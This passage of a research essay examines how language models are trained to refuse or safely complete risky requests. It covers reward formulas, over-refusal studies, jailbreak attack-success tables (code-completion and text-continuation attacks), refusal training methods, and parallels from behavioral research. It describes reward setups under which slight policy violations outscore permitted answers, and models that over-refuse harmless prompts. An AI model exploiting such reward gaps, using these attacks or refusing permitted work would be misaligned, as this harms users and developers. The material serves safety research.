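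$$r = h \cdot s$$

### When a slight overstep earns the most

The product gives a dangerous answer no reward and an unhelpful answer little, even if its other score is high. Its effect near the refusal boundary depends on the exact scores. The table compares the product with three other rewards, using invented scores for four answers to the car-thief question. "Refuse or fail" gives 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. "No violations" gives a fully compliant answer its helpfulness score and any other answer 0.

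| Response | $h$ | $s$ | Refuse or fail | No violations | $h \cdot s$ | $h \cdot s^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slight overstep | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Permitted overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Refuse-or-fail trains the model to refuse a question that the policy lets it answer. The product avoids this. If the model samples each response once, the refusal scores 0.31 less than the average of the other three responses, so training makes it less likely. A score for safety alone, even a graded one, would have favored the refusal.

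But the product is also higher for the slight overstep than for the permitted overview, 0.63 against 0.60. This happens whenever the overstep's safety score is higher than the overview's helpfulness score divided by the overstep's, here 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. A safety score of 0.7 is therefore too lenient, though it may seem reasonable for a small mistake.

Squaring the safety score makes the penalty steeper and gives the overview the higher reward. But a milder violation with a safety score of 0.85 would still earn 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.65, more than the overview's 0.60. As long as the penalty shrinks smoothly to zero at the boundary, some small violation may earn more because of its extra helpfulness. A sudden drop in the safety score at the boundary prevents this. If the grader never gives a violation more than 0.5 for safety, no violation can earn more than 0.5, which is less than the overview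 earns. The grader can still score severe violations lower than mild ones.

The less help the policy allows, the further the safety score must drop for a violation to earn less than the best permitted response. Suppose the user has said they want to steal a car, so the model may only refuse and suggest something else, which earns a helpfulness score of 0.3. Partial instructions that score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety earn a product of 0.36, more than the best permitted response. Counting indirect helpfulness reduces this problem, because a refusal can then earn a higher score, such as 0.5, for its advice.

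Yuan and colleagues also mention Safe-RLHF, a method that limits the average severity of violations. In its simplest form, the reward is $h - \lambda(1-s)$, where the developer or the training procedure raises $\lambda$ until violations are rare enough. In both earlier examples, any $\lambda$ above 1 gives the permitted response the higher reward. Subtraction has the advantage that the penalty for a given violation doesn't depend on how helpful the answer is. However, the model can stay within a limit on the average and still commit violations on particular prompts.

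A small error in the scores can have a large effect on training. Suppose the model has stopped giving full details and flat refusals, and a group contains two oversteps and two overviews. Their mean reward is 0.615 and the standard deviation is 0.015, so GRPO gives each overstep an advantage of +1 and each overview −1. A reward difference of 0.3 instead of 0.03 would produce equally strong updates. Ranking has a similar effect earlier in training. With the four responses in the table, GOPO gives the overstep an advantage of 2 and the overview 0.67, whereas GRPO gives them about 1.04 and 0.94. Near the boundary, developers should therefore check which of two similar responses scores higher before worrying about the size of the scores.

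### Why potential-based shaping offers no guarantee

A well-known theorem in reinforcement learning shows how to add hints to a reward without changing which behavior is best. In lecture slides on the original paper, Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem the theorem addresses with a bicycle that has to reach a goal. The bicycle loses 1 point per step, and a trainer tries to help by adding 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward then gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain a point by going forward and back, and can repeat this forever. In a 1998 experiment with a similar reward, the learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

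The solution is to charge for moving away whatever the learner earned for moving closer. The trainer gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, an estimate of how promising it is, and pays for the change:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. A step back now costs 4 points in the bicycle example, and the round trip loses 2, exactly as it did without the hints. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that bonuses of this form never change which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other kind of bonus may do so, unless one makes further assumptions about the task. In a recent review, Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, still treats this as the standard guarantee for fixed shaping signals.

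The proof is easiest to see by adding up the bonuses over a whole episode of $T$ steps. Almost everything cancels, which leaves

$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The learner's actions can change the final state $s_T$ but not the starting state $s_0$. In tasks that end, the potential of every final state therefore has to be zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. The total bonus is then the same for every course of action.

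For a language model, each partial response is a state and the finished response is a final state. A severity score breaks the condition because it depends on the finished response, with 0.7 for the overstep and 1 for the overview, so it changes which response is best. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone has the same weakness, according to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026).

Making the severity score potential-based wouldn't help. All the responses in a group start from the same prompt, so a potential-based bonus would add the same amount to each total, and the group baseline would subtract it. The bonus could only affect training that assigns credit to separate parts of a response. In any case, the severity score is part of the goal itself, the product $h \cdot s$, rather than a hint toward some other goal that the developer wants to preserve, so the developer has to make sure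 that the product ranks responses correctly.

### The controlled comparison

Yuan and colleagues tested their method on two models set up like OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the training data the same, but trained one model to refuse and the other with safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. Two thirds of the prompts concerned illicit behavior, and the rest covered hate, sexual content and sensitive information. A reasoning model classified the intent of each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use (apparently legitimate but open to misuse). It also graded each answer as safe or unsafe and scored the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

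The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. Its safe answers scored slightly higher for helpfulness on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than a point higher on malicious ones. Some of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the helpfulness scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2, and a useful alternative scores 3. The model could therefore gain a point or more on these prompts without giving users any of what they had asked for.

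When the safe-completion model failed, its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. Looking only at unsafe answers can be misleading, because a model could lower their average severity by adding mild failures without reducing the number of severe ones. Yuan and colleagues also compared severity across all answers, including safe ones, and again found a shift from more severe categories to less severe ones. A graded safety score should produce this shift, whereas refuse-or-fail gives the model no reason to prefer a mild violation to a severe one.

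The safe-completion model did worse than the refusal-trained one in one area, giving unsafe answers slightly more often to malicious prompts about illicit behavior. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably of low severity. One possible cause is that the reward is a product, so partial help can outscore the best permitted response when the policy allows very little. They did not test that explanation, and a model that learns to give partial help might make such mistakes under any reward.

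Human reviewers then compared the two models on 2,000 of the prompts about illicit behavior. Three to five people judged each pair of answers, without seeing the OpenAI policy that had shaped the training. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The share they considered clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, with ties in the rest.

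On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. Biology is a hard case for refusal training because an attacker's question often looks the same as a student's.

This is good evidence that the whole method works better than OpenAI's earlier refusal training. It can't show how much the graded score contributed, because the policy, the response modes and the reward all changed together. A model might have improved as much with the new policy and demonstrations and a reward that gave zero for any violation. That reward ranks the permitted overview first in the four-response example. A developer could find out by training several copies of one model with the same policy and demonstrations and varying only the reward. The most useful comparison would be between the product and the "no violations"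 reward, because they differ only in how they score violations.

### From o3 to GPT-5

The comparison between OpenAI's released models shows larger gains but is weaker evidence about the training method. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and it was more helpful on all three kinds of prompt. Human reviewers rated 90% of its answers and 85% of o3's as safe. They found its answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%, and they judged its answers clearly unsafe half as often as o3's.

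On the biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers on these prompts.

The two models differ in architecture, training data and general ability as well as in safety training, so some of the improvement may not be due to safe completions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models are especially good at learning this behavior. This is plausible because writing a useful answer that stops short of a forbidden detail takes more skill than refusing. But they compared only one pair of models at each level of ability, and only the lower pair was matched.

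### Scoring the reasoning and the answer separately

The safe-completion reward depends only on the final answer, although a reasoning model may write much more text before it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) scores the reasoning and the answer separately. On harmful prompts, the model gets a higher reward for a safe answer but also, unexpectedly, for *harmful* reasoning before it.

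Kim and Kumar argue that reasoning about safety is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the models rarely explored a harmful line of thought, but when they did, their answers tended to become harmful too. A model that can't consider a dangerous interpretation without acting on it may have to refuse anything ambiguous. Kim and Kumar wanted a model that could explore such an interpretation, reject it and still give a safe answer.

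For harmful prompts, the scores come from a moderation system that estimates how harmful a text is in several categories. The answer's score is 1 minus its highest harmfulness estimate, so more severe violations score lower. The reasoning's score is its own highest harmfulness estimate, capped at 0.3. For harmless prompts, the score depends only on helpfulness.

Kim and Kumar first added the two scores and applied the total to the whole response. The answers soon became as safe as possible, but the reasoning grew increasingly harmful. The effect spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful. They then updated the model only on responses whose answers could still become safer, and the harmful reasoning declined. Finally, they applied each score only to the part of the text it rated. The reasoning then became moderately more harmful, while the answers stayed safe and helpful.

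This resembles foodforthought's clicker proposal, in which the trainer marks the part of a response that deserves the feedback. The result supports the proposal, because the same scores worked much better when each applied only to the text it was about.

The final model, SEAR-1.5B, is an average of the weights from four training runs. Kim and Kumar combined its resistance to attacks and its rate of answering harmless boundary prompts into one score, where 1 is perfect. SEAR-1.5B scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 for a model trained on the combined total and 0.892 for one trained only on the safety of the answer. They averaged the weights of the other two models in the same way.

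The differences are modest, and the combined score is a slightly odd measure. It is the quadratic mean of the two rates (the square root of the average of their squares), which favors uneven results. A model with rates of 100% and 80% gets 0.906, while one with 90% on both gets 0.900. A model that resisted every attack by refusing every prompt would still get 0.707. Any answer to a harmless prompt also counts as a success, even if the answer is poor.

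The experiment shows that a developer can reduce over-refusal by changing which part of the response receives the reward. It doesn't test whether grading by severity is better than hard rejection, because all three versions used the graded safety score for the answer. The method's obvious drawback is that it trains a model to write out harmful plans, so a developer who used it would need to keep the reasoning away from users.

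### Telling the user what is missing

A user who gets an overview may take it for the best answer the model could give, whereas a refusal makes it clear that the model has withheld something. GPT-5's reply about the pyrogen begins by stating what it won't provide. The safe-completion reward encourages this to some extent, because indirect helpfulness includes being open about refusals. But the formula has no separate term for openness, so an overview that silently omits a detail could score as well as one that mentions the omission. A developer could correct this by giving a low helpfulness score to any answer that leaves something out for safety reasons without saying so.

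Published refusal rates, such as the very low ones in Anthropic's recent system cards (the reports it publishes with new models), don't reflect this problem, because an answer that leaves out important parts may not look like a refusal. Anthropic has also moved toward scoring the content of answers. Yuan and colleagues cite its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which describes a preference for responses that both follow the policy and are more helpful. They see this as balancing the two aims implicitly, without a formula like theirs.

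## Showing the model a better response

A severity score measures how far a response was from acceptable, but unlike a correction, it doesn't include a better response. *Uma revisão sistemática da literatura sobre procedimentos de correção de erros* (Baia, Silva and colleagues, 2025), a review of how therapists correct errors in autistic learners, gives the example of a learner who looks at a picture of an orange and says "apple". The therapist could answer "No, try again", say that it isn't an apple, or say that it isn't an apple but an orange. Behavior analysts count all three replies as error correction, although only the last contains the right answer and the first is close to hard rejection.

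### A randomized trial of error correction

Terrace believed that errors themselves harm the learner, in which case a correction comes too late. In a trial published in 2020, Justin Leaf and colleagues randomly assigned 28 autistic people to errorless learning or error correction. The task was to name things, which behavior analysts call tacting. Behaviorist Book Club's *Comparing Error Correction to Errorless Learning* explains that a teacher using errorless learning gives a hint before the learner can make a mistake. With error correction, the learner answers first and the teacher corrects any mistake.

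The abstract appears in Autism Partnership Foundation's *APF’s research featured as ABAI’s article of the week*. Leaf and colleagues recorded how many sets of items the learners mastered, how they answered before, during and after teaching, how efficient the teaching was, and whether it provoked problem behavior. Both procedures were efficient and rarely provoked problem behavior. When answering without help, learners in the error-correction group gave significantly more wrong answers and also significantly more right ones.

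This trial is evidence against the strong claim that errors harm learning. The extra right answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a learner who gets a hint first has fewer chances to answer alone. A trial with 28 people could also miss a moderate difference, and problem behavior was too rare for one group to show much less of it than the other. More importantly for refusal training, these learners heard the right answer after a mistake, so the trial doesn't show what happens when a mistake leads only to a penalty.

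Behaviorist Book Club's *An analysis of error-correction procedures during discrimination training* describes a 1991 experiment in which Rodgers and Iwata taught seven learners with developmental delays to match items. The learners learned faster with extra practice after each error than with reinforcement of right answers alone. Corrections can teach people, but people may also improve just to escape them, so Rodgers and Iwata also tried an arrangement in which learners could avoid extra work. A model has no motive to escape corrections, so it may not get all the benefit from them that people do.

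### What reviews of error correction conclude

Baia and colleagues found 18 experiments with a total of 117 participants. Twelve reported that error correction achieved its aims, and in the other six the results varied with the learner and the skill. None reported a negative result. Only two mentioned side effects, both from a procedure that makes the learner repeat the right answer several times after each mistake. Some children said they disliked it, and one child who already had some problem behavior showed much more of it.

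In their 2019 review, Cariveau and colleagues could not name a best procedure for correcting errors. In "demonstration", the teacher gives the right answer and ends the trial. In "active student response", the learner also has to repeat the answer. Two fairly recent comparisons favored demonstration and an older one favored repetition. Researchers also use different names for similar procedures, which makes studies hard to compare, according to Behaviorist Book Club's article on the review, *A review of error correction procedures during instruction for children*. The best choice may depend on the learner. In *An assessment of error-correction procedures for learners with autism* (2013), briefly testing several procedures correctly predicted which would work best for four of five children.

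This disagreement has no counterpart in supervised fine-tuning. A child can watch a demonstration without practicing the answer, but training a model on a demonstration consists of making that answer more probable. For the same reason, the question of whether to reward a corrected answer doesn't arise with models, though it matters with children. In *Evaluating the use of programmed reinforcement in a correction procedure with children*, autistic children generally learned names faster when the teacher also reinforced the right answers they gave during correction, a practice some handbooks advise against.

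### A reason without a stock refusal

A trainer who shows the model a response to a prohibited request must decide what that response should contain. Most refusals in safety datasets open with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and continue with a reason. *Refuse without Refusal* tests the two parts separately. The researchers took 256 harmful requests with refusals from a public safety dataset and had a large model rewrite the refusals in several versions, changing as little else as possible. They added 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers and fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with no earlier instruction training.

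The table gives results for two of the models. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, and the two figures for harmful prompts are for AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

| Refusals in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless answered | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answered | Mistral-7B: harmless answered | Mistral-7B: harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3%, 2% | 56% | 5%, 1% |
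| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2%, 2% | 49% | 1%, 0% |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 60% | 2%, 4% | 60% | 3%, 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2%, 6% | 75% | 4%, 6% |
| Reason that names the request | 80% | 4%, 5% | 83% | 6%, 8% |
| Generic reason | 66% | 3%, 2% | 69% | 4%, 3% |

Training Llama on reasons alone, without the stock sentence, nearly doubled the share of harmless prompts it answered. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on both parts declined and advised caution when handling balloons, while the model trained on reasons alone gave instructions. Reasons that named the request ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") also led to fewer false refusals than reasons that referred to "this kind of behavior". The pattern was the same for all four models when GPT-5.1 graded the responses.

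The researchers conclude that stock refusals make it harder for a model to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The results for Llama support this: its $d'$, calculated from XSTest and AdvBench, rises from 1.8 with both the stock refusal and the reason to 2.6 with the reason alone. For Mistral, $d'$ rises only from 2.3 to 2.4, while the share of MaliciousInstruct requests it answers rises from 0% to 6%. Mistral seems to have become more willing to answer without becoming much better at telling the prompts apart. Both this interpretation and the researchers' conclusion are uncertain, because the models answer so few harmful prompts that a few more or fewer answers could change these values.

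Removing the stock sentence did not make jailbreaks more successful. Averaged over four test sets, Llama complied with 20% of harmful requests after training on reasons alone and 21% after training on both parts, while Mistral complied with 15% and 16%. Training on the stock sentence alone led to more compliance, 25% for Llama and 27% for Mistral, so the reason seems to make refusals more resistant to jailbreaks as well as more selective.

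### Why the opening sentence matters

Putting the same stock sentence at the end of the response removed much of the harm to Llama. A model writes from left to right, so it has to base a refusal in the first sentence on the request alone, and the rest of the response follows from that refusal. A fixed opening also means that the responses to all harmful prompts in the training data start with the same few tokens. The model can learn to produce those tokens from any cue the prompts share, including an alarming word. When the response opens with a reason instead, the first words differ for each request, so the model has to use more of the request to produce them.

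If this is right, an opening sentence can cause trouble even when it isn't a refusal. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the share of XSTest prompts that Llama answered fell from 71% to 44%, close to the 39% with a stock refusal. The model presumably learned to associate the phrase with prompts it should decline. Using 15 differently worded refusals instead of one raised the share to 55%, still below the 71% with no opening sentence.

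The single-word experiment, in which only requests containing a word such as "kill" got the stock refusal, gives weaker support than its averages suggest. With "shoot", the share of harmless prompts the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. With "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the stock refusal was paired with any of the other four words. Each word had only 50 test prompts, so the drop specific to "money" is about three prompts.

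The advantage of giving reasons also appeared without any training. When the researchers put example conversations in the prompt, Llama answered 81% of the XSTest prompts if the examples declined with a reason alone, and 52% if they began with a stock refusal. The weights were the same in both cases, so gradients can't fully explain the difference. The model was also continuing the pattern of the examples.

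In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 models to reflect on safety before responding, which significantly reduced false refusals while maintaining safety. Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Safety is Not Only About Refusal*, also trained models to reason explicitly about safety before responding.

A response that gives only a reason may never plainly tell the user that the model is declining. For example, if a user asks about a crime and the model replies only that it is illegal and dangerous, the reply could read as a clumsy attempt at an answer. Putting the refusal at the end, after the reason, makes the refusal clear but causes some extra false refusals.

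### Turning back partway through a bad answer

Ordinary demonstrations show a model how to begin a refusal but not how to refuse after it has begun to comply. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) attacked two Llama 3 models with 800 prompts each and found that the models almost never refused once they had begun to comply. The smaller model refused within the first five tokens 478 times and later than that only twice. For the larger model, the counts were 441 and two.

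Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training, uses a harmful request $q$ together with a safe response $r$ and a harmful response $\hat r$. It adds two losses:

$$-\log P_\theta(r \mid q, \hat r_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|\hat r|} \log P_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid q, \hat r_{<t})$$

The left-hand term is the prefix loss, for which the trainer cuts the harmful response off at a random point $k$ and trains the model to continue from there with the whole safe response. The right-hand term, the transition loss, trains the model to write "sorry" next at every position in the harmful response. A harmful response of 200 tokens therefore trains the model to break off at one position under the prefix loss and at 200 under the transition loss. Neither term trains the model to write the harmful text, which serves only as context.

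Yuan, Jiao and colleagues used 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary examples. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe responses, and a model trained to misbehave wrote the harmful ones. They tested the result with six kinds of attack, including one that hides the request in a piece of code to complete and one that removes the chat formatting so that the model continues the text. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3 70B. The averages for the three middle rows are calculated from the separate results.

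| Safety training | Code completion | Text continuation | Average of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0 | 95.0 | 70.6 |
| DPO on the same safety data | 87.5 | 85.0 | 60.9 |
| Prefix loss added | 88.0 | 25.0 | 47.3 |
| Transition loss added | 28.0 | 5.0 | 14.6 |
| Both losses added | 21.5 | 4.0 | 8.8 |

DPO and Decoupled Refusal Training used the same safe and harmful responses but gave the model different feedback. DPO trained it to prefer the whole safe response to the whole harmful one. Decoupled Refusal Training showed it what to do at each point in the harmful response and was far more effective, so having bad examples in the training data was evidently not enough on its own.

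The model trained to turn back rarely gave harmful steps before doing so. When the researchers counted any harmful step as a success for the attacker, the average attack success rate rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%. General ability on mathematics, knowledge and chat hardly changed, with an average score of 81.4 against 81.9. When they applied the method to the official chat version of the same model, the attack success rate fell from 34.9% to 2.2%, and the ability score fell a little more than before, from 89.3 to 87.0.

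The drawback was over-refusal, which rose from 18.8% to 64.0% on XSTest. The transition loss is probably the cause. It trains the model to say "sorry" after each of the first words of a harmful answer, and those words are often as harmless as the first words of any other answer. It also uses the same word every time, which is the kind of fixed cue that caused false refusals in *Refuse without Refusal*.

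Including 200 XSTest prompts among more than 60,000 training examples greatly reduced over-refusal, to 18.0%, while the success rate of attacks rose to 13.2%. The researchers measured over-refusal on the remaining XSTest prompts, which follow the same patterns as the ones in training, so it may fall less on other harmless prompts.

This method resembles foodforthought's suggestion of resuming just before a response went wrong, but here another model wrote the error, and the model in training may never have made that mistake. The correction also leads only to a refusal. For the near miss about car thieves, a trainer would want the model to leave out the equipment setup and finish the overview. The prefix loss could teach this if $r$ were the rest of a permitted answer, but the transition loss could not, because it requires one particular word.

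### Adding alternatives while the model runs

In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) keep the refusal and try to improve what follows it, without any training. They use activation steering, which adds vectors to the model's activations as it writes. One vector points from the average activations for harmful prompts that the model answers to the average for harmful prompts that it refuses. A second points from curt refusals to refusals that explain the danger and suggest a safe alternative. They obtained both kinds of refusal by giving the model the same harmful prompts with different instructions, and then removed from the second vector whatever it shared with the first.

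The refusal vector weakens over the course of the response while the alternatives vector strengthens, so the response opens with a refusal and moves on to something more useful. At token $i$ of a maximum length $T$, the refusal vector's starting strength is multiplied by $1-\sqrt{i/T}$ and the alternatives vector's by $1+\sqrt{i/T}$. If the maximum is 400 tokens, then by token 100 the push toward refusing has halved and the push toward alternatives is 50% stronger than at the start.

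The method steers the model only if its activations for the request point toward refusal on average across layers. This check was more consistent than two earlier ones, one of which also flagged many ordinary math problems, while the other missed many harmful prompts. Kwon and colleagues report that the method made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B respond more constructively to harmful requests and preserved their performance on harmless prompts. Models that otherwise refused curtly benefited most.

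The check measures the model's inclination to refuse, not the harmfulness of the request. ALTSTEER therefore doesn't steer the model when it is inclined to answer a harmful request, and pushes it further toward refusal when it is inclined to refuse a harmless one. This means ALTSTEER can make a refusal more helpful but does little to correct which requests the model refuses. Because it doesn't change the weights, though, its fixed opening can't spread to other prompts the way a trained one can.

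Any suggested alternative could contain something harmful, a risk that a curt refusal avoids. Kwon and colleagues measure this risk as the leakage rate, the share of alternatives that are unsafe. If a model offers alternatives in 80% of its responses and the leakage rate is 5%, then 76% of its responses contain a safe alternative and 4% contain an unsafe one. A test that counted only refusals would miss the unsafe alternatives, because the responses containing them also begin by refusing.

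### Training on critiques and revisions

Some methods in the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* train a model on critiques as well as revised answers. A critique of the car-thief answer would often apply to an answer about picking locks too, so a model trained this way might need fewer corrected examples for each new topic. But a model trained only to revise after a critique may still give the same first answer, and users don't send critiques with their questions. The developer then has to run a critic alongside the model or train the model further to give the revised answer straight away.

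Human teachers often skip the critique. *Ten Instructional Design Efforts to Help Behavior Analysts Take Up the Torch* describes corrections in Direct Instruction, a method based on carefully scripted lessons. When a student gets the word "grimy" wrong, the teacher says that it means very dirty and asks again, without explaining why the answer was wrong. The correction always ends with the student giving the right answer. This works for a fact with one short answer, but a boundary prompt has many acceptable answers, and showing the model one of them doesn't make clear which features the policy requires.

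A model can write critiques with little human labor, and Anthropic's Constitutional AI showed in 2022 that a model can judge responses against written principles. But the critiques may be wrong. According to the survey, self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the model it criticizes, and a separately trained critic improves reasoning. A critic can check code by running it, but it has no similar test for whether an answer about car theft is too detailed.

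Training can make a model more likely to follow a bad critique. If every critique in the training data is correct, following the critique always leads to the right revision, so the model isn't trained to disagree. Suppose the critic then objects to the permitted overview because it mentions theft, and the model replaces the overview with a refusal. If the developer uses that revision as a demonstration, the model learns to refuse requests that the policy permits. Including some mistaken critiques in the training data, with the original answer as the correct output, would at least give the model a reason to check a critique before following it.

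Bad corrections can hurt people's learning too. Behaviorist Book Club gives the abstract of a 2011 experiment in which three autistic students learned the names of nonsense shapes while the teacher made mistakes in none, half or all of the corrections. All three did best when the teacher made no mistakes, and two did about equally badly whether the mistakes were in half or all of the corrections.

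A model trained on demonstrations should learn to match the proportions in its data, because this minimizes the loss. It should give the right answer about half the time if half the corrections for a prompt are right, and almost never if none are. Random mistakes in a small share of corrections would do limited damage, because the right answer would remain the most probable. Systematic mistakes are worse, because more data from the same critic doesn't help. For example, a critic that objects to every mention of theft is wrong on every harmless prompt that mentions it.

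### The cost of a score, a reason and a correction

The near miss about car thieves can get any of these kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What the trainer supplies | What the model still has to find | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | A number for each new response | A better response, by sampling | Favors the wrong response in a comparison |
| Reason | A sentence about the fault | How to repair it | May spoil a good answer |
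| Corrected answer | A complete response | Which of its features matter | The model imitates the mistake |

A severity score in steps of 0.1 carries at most about 3.5 bits of information, compared with one bit for pass or fail. A corrected answer of 100 tokens carries about 100 bits if the model gives each token a probability of one half. Most of those bits concern wording unrelated to the policy, which the model also learns. A correction that keeps the model's overview and rewrites only the sentence about equipment avoids much of this, particularly if the trainer computes the loss on that sentence alone.

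Scoring a response takes much less work than writing a correction, because an automatic grader can score thousands of new responses as the model changes. But scoring is inefficient when good responses are rare. If the model gives the permitted overview 1% of the time, the developer would need about 100 samples on average to see it once, while a single written correction supplies it immediately.

Writing a reason takes more work than giving a score but less than writing a correction, and one reason can cover many prompts. None of these experiments compares all three kinds of feedback on the same boundary prompts, so deciding when to use each is partly a guess. A sensible approach would be to write corrections for prompts on which every sampled answer fails, and to switch to scores once the model sometimes gives an acceptable answer.

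## What makes learned refusals break down

A brittle refusal may disappear when someone fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose, or fail when a familiar kind of request appears in a new setting. Animals also lose learned restraint, and most research on this concerns extinction, in which a response stops producing food.

### Pigeons that pecked at green for the first time

In 1969, Terrace tested whether pigeons trained without errors would still leave the green key alone once pecking at red no longer brought food. He trained some groups with errors and others without. Some pigeons learned under a "free operant" procedure, in which only some pecks at red brought food. Others learned in separate trials, in which every peck at red brought food. He then stopped the food and kept alternating the two colors.

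During extinction, the birds that had learned without errors in separate trials pecked persistently at green for the first time. The errorless birds from the free operant procedure kept leaving green alone. The two procedures differed in more than how often they gave food, so Terrace ran a second experiment that kept the separate trials but gave food for only some pecks at red. These errorless birds also left green alone during extinction. The weakness therefore came from combining errorless training with food for every peck at red.

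Many responses last longer after food stops if they earned food only some of the time, which psychologists call the partial-reinforcement extinction effect. One older theory is that an animal fed intermittently learns to keep going when frustrated, because food has often followed frustration. Another is that it learns to keep going when it remembers an unrewarded trial, because food has often followed that memory. Neither theory easily explains experiments in which one animal learns about two cues in the same sessions, one always rewarded and one sometimes. The animal still gives up sooner on the cue that always brought food, even though frustration and memory should carry over from one cue to the other.

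Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024), in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, propose that each unrewarded response adds to an inhibition $I$, which can't exceed 1:

$$I \leftarrow I + \alpha(1-I)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A pigeon that has always received food starts extinction with no inhibition, so its first unrewarded peck adds $\alpha$ to the inhibition. If intermittent food has already raised the inhibition to 0.4, the first peck in extinction adds only $0.6\alpha$, and pecking declines more slowly.

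To test this, Seitz and colleagues trained pigeons with two cues that always led to food for pecking and two that did so on a quarter of trials. For one of the latter two, they removed the response key on unrewarded trials, so the birds saw the cue but could not peck. The partial-reinforcement effect appeared only for the other cue, where the key was always present. Apparently the birds had to peck without reward for the response to last, and going unfed was not enough.

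The pigeons' result is not a good reason for a developer to withhold the reward from some correct refusals. If every response to a prompt scores zero, REINFORCE with a separate baseline for each prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so no extinction occurs. Something like the pigeons' result could occur if the baseline were a running average that moved a tenth of the way toward each new score. Once the reward stopped, the score minus the baseline would be −1, −0.9, −0.81 and so on for a refusal that had always scored 1, for a total of −10. For a refusal that had scored 1 a quarter of the time, the total would be only −2.5. The slow baseline causes this decline, so the developer can fix it by changing the baseline.

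### Why trainers reinforce an alternative

Extinction can make a behavior more frequent before it declines, which is called an extinction burst. *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995) analyzed 113 data sets from applied research and found bursts in 24% of them. Bursts appeared in 36% of cases when therapists used extinction alone and in 12% when they combined it with other procedures. The comparison wasn't randomized, so the combined treatments may have gone to easier cases.

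Even so, bursts are one reason therapists usually reinforce an alternative while they extinguish a problem behavior, for example by giving a child attention for asking but not for hitting. The alternative also continues to earn rewards, which may prevent aggression like that of Rilling and Caplan's pigeons.

An extinction burst has no counterpart in REINFORCE, where a missing reward never makes a response more likely. Another side effect of extinction, more varied responding, has a loose counterpart. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, rats given a row of levers spread their presses more widely once food stopped. The variety bonus that Chen and colleagues studied also spreads probability over more responses when all scores are equal, but only because a developer has added the bonus.

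Supplying an alternative makes sense for models too, though for a different reason. Penalizing one response makes others more likely, and supplying an alternative lets the trainer choose which one.

The old behavior tends to return when the alternative stops working, which is called resurgence. *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* gives the example of a person who has learned to communicate instead of being destructive, and whose tablet then runs out of battery, so communicating goes unrewarded for a long time.

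In *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence*, Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues (2025) tested a way to prevent this with 49 rats. For 25 sessions, the rats earned food by pressing one lever. For the next 13, that lever produced no food. A second lever produced food in every session for one group and in alternate sessions for the other four. Depending on the group, the alternate sessions without food lasted 5, 15 or 30 minutes, or grew from 5 to 30, while the sessions with food always lasted 30. After these 13 sessions, neither lever produced food for any group.

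When the second lever stopped working permanently, the rats whose second lever had always worked went back to the old lever and pressed it significantly more than every other group except the one with 5-minute off sessions. Rats with 15-minute off sessions showed a small increase, and those with 30-minute or lengthening off sessions showed no significant increase. The off sessions did not raise total presses on the old lever during treatment. The rats had apparently learned that a useless second lever was no sign that the old one worked again. Earlier studies that Shahan and colleagues review found that simply extending the treatment has little effect on resurgence.

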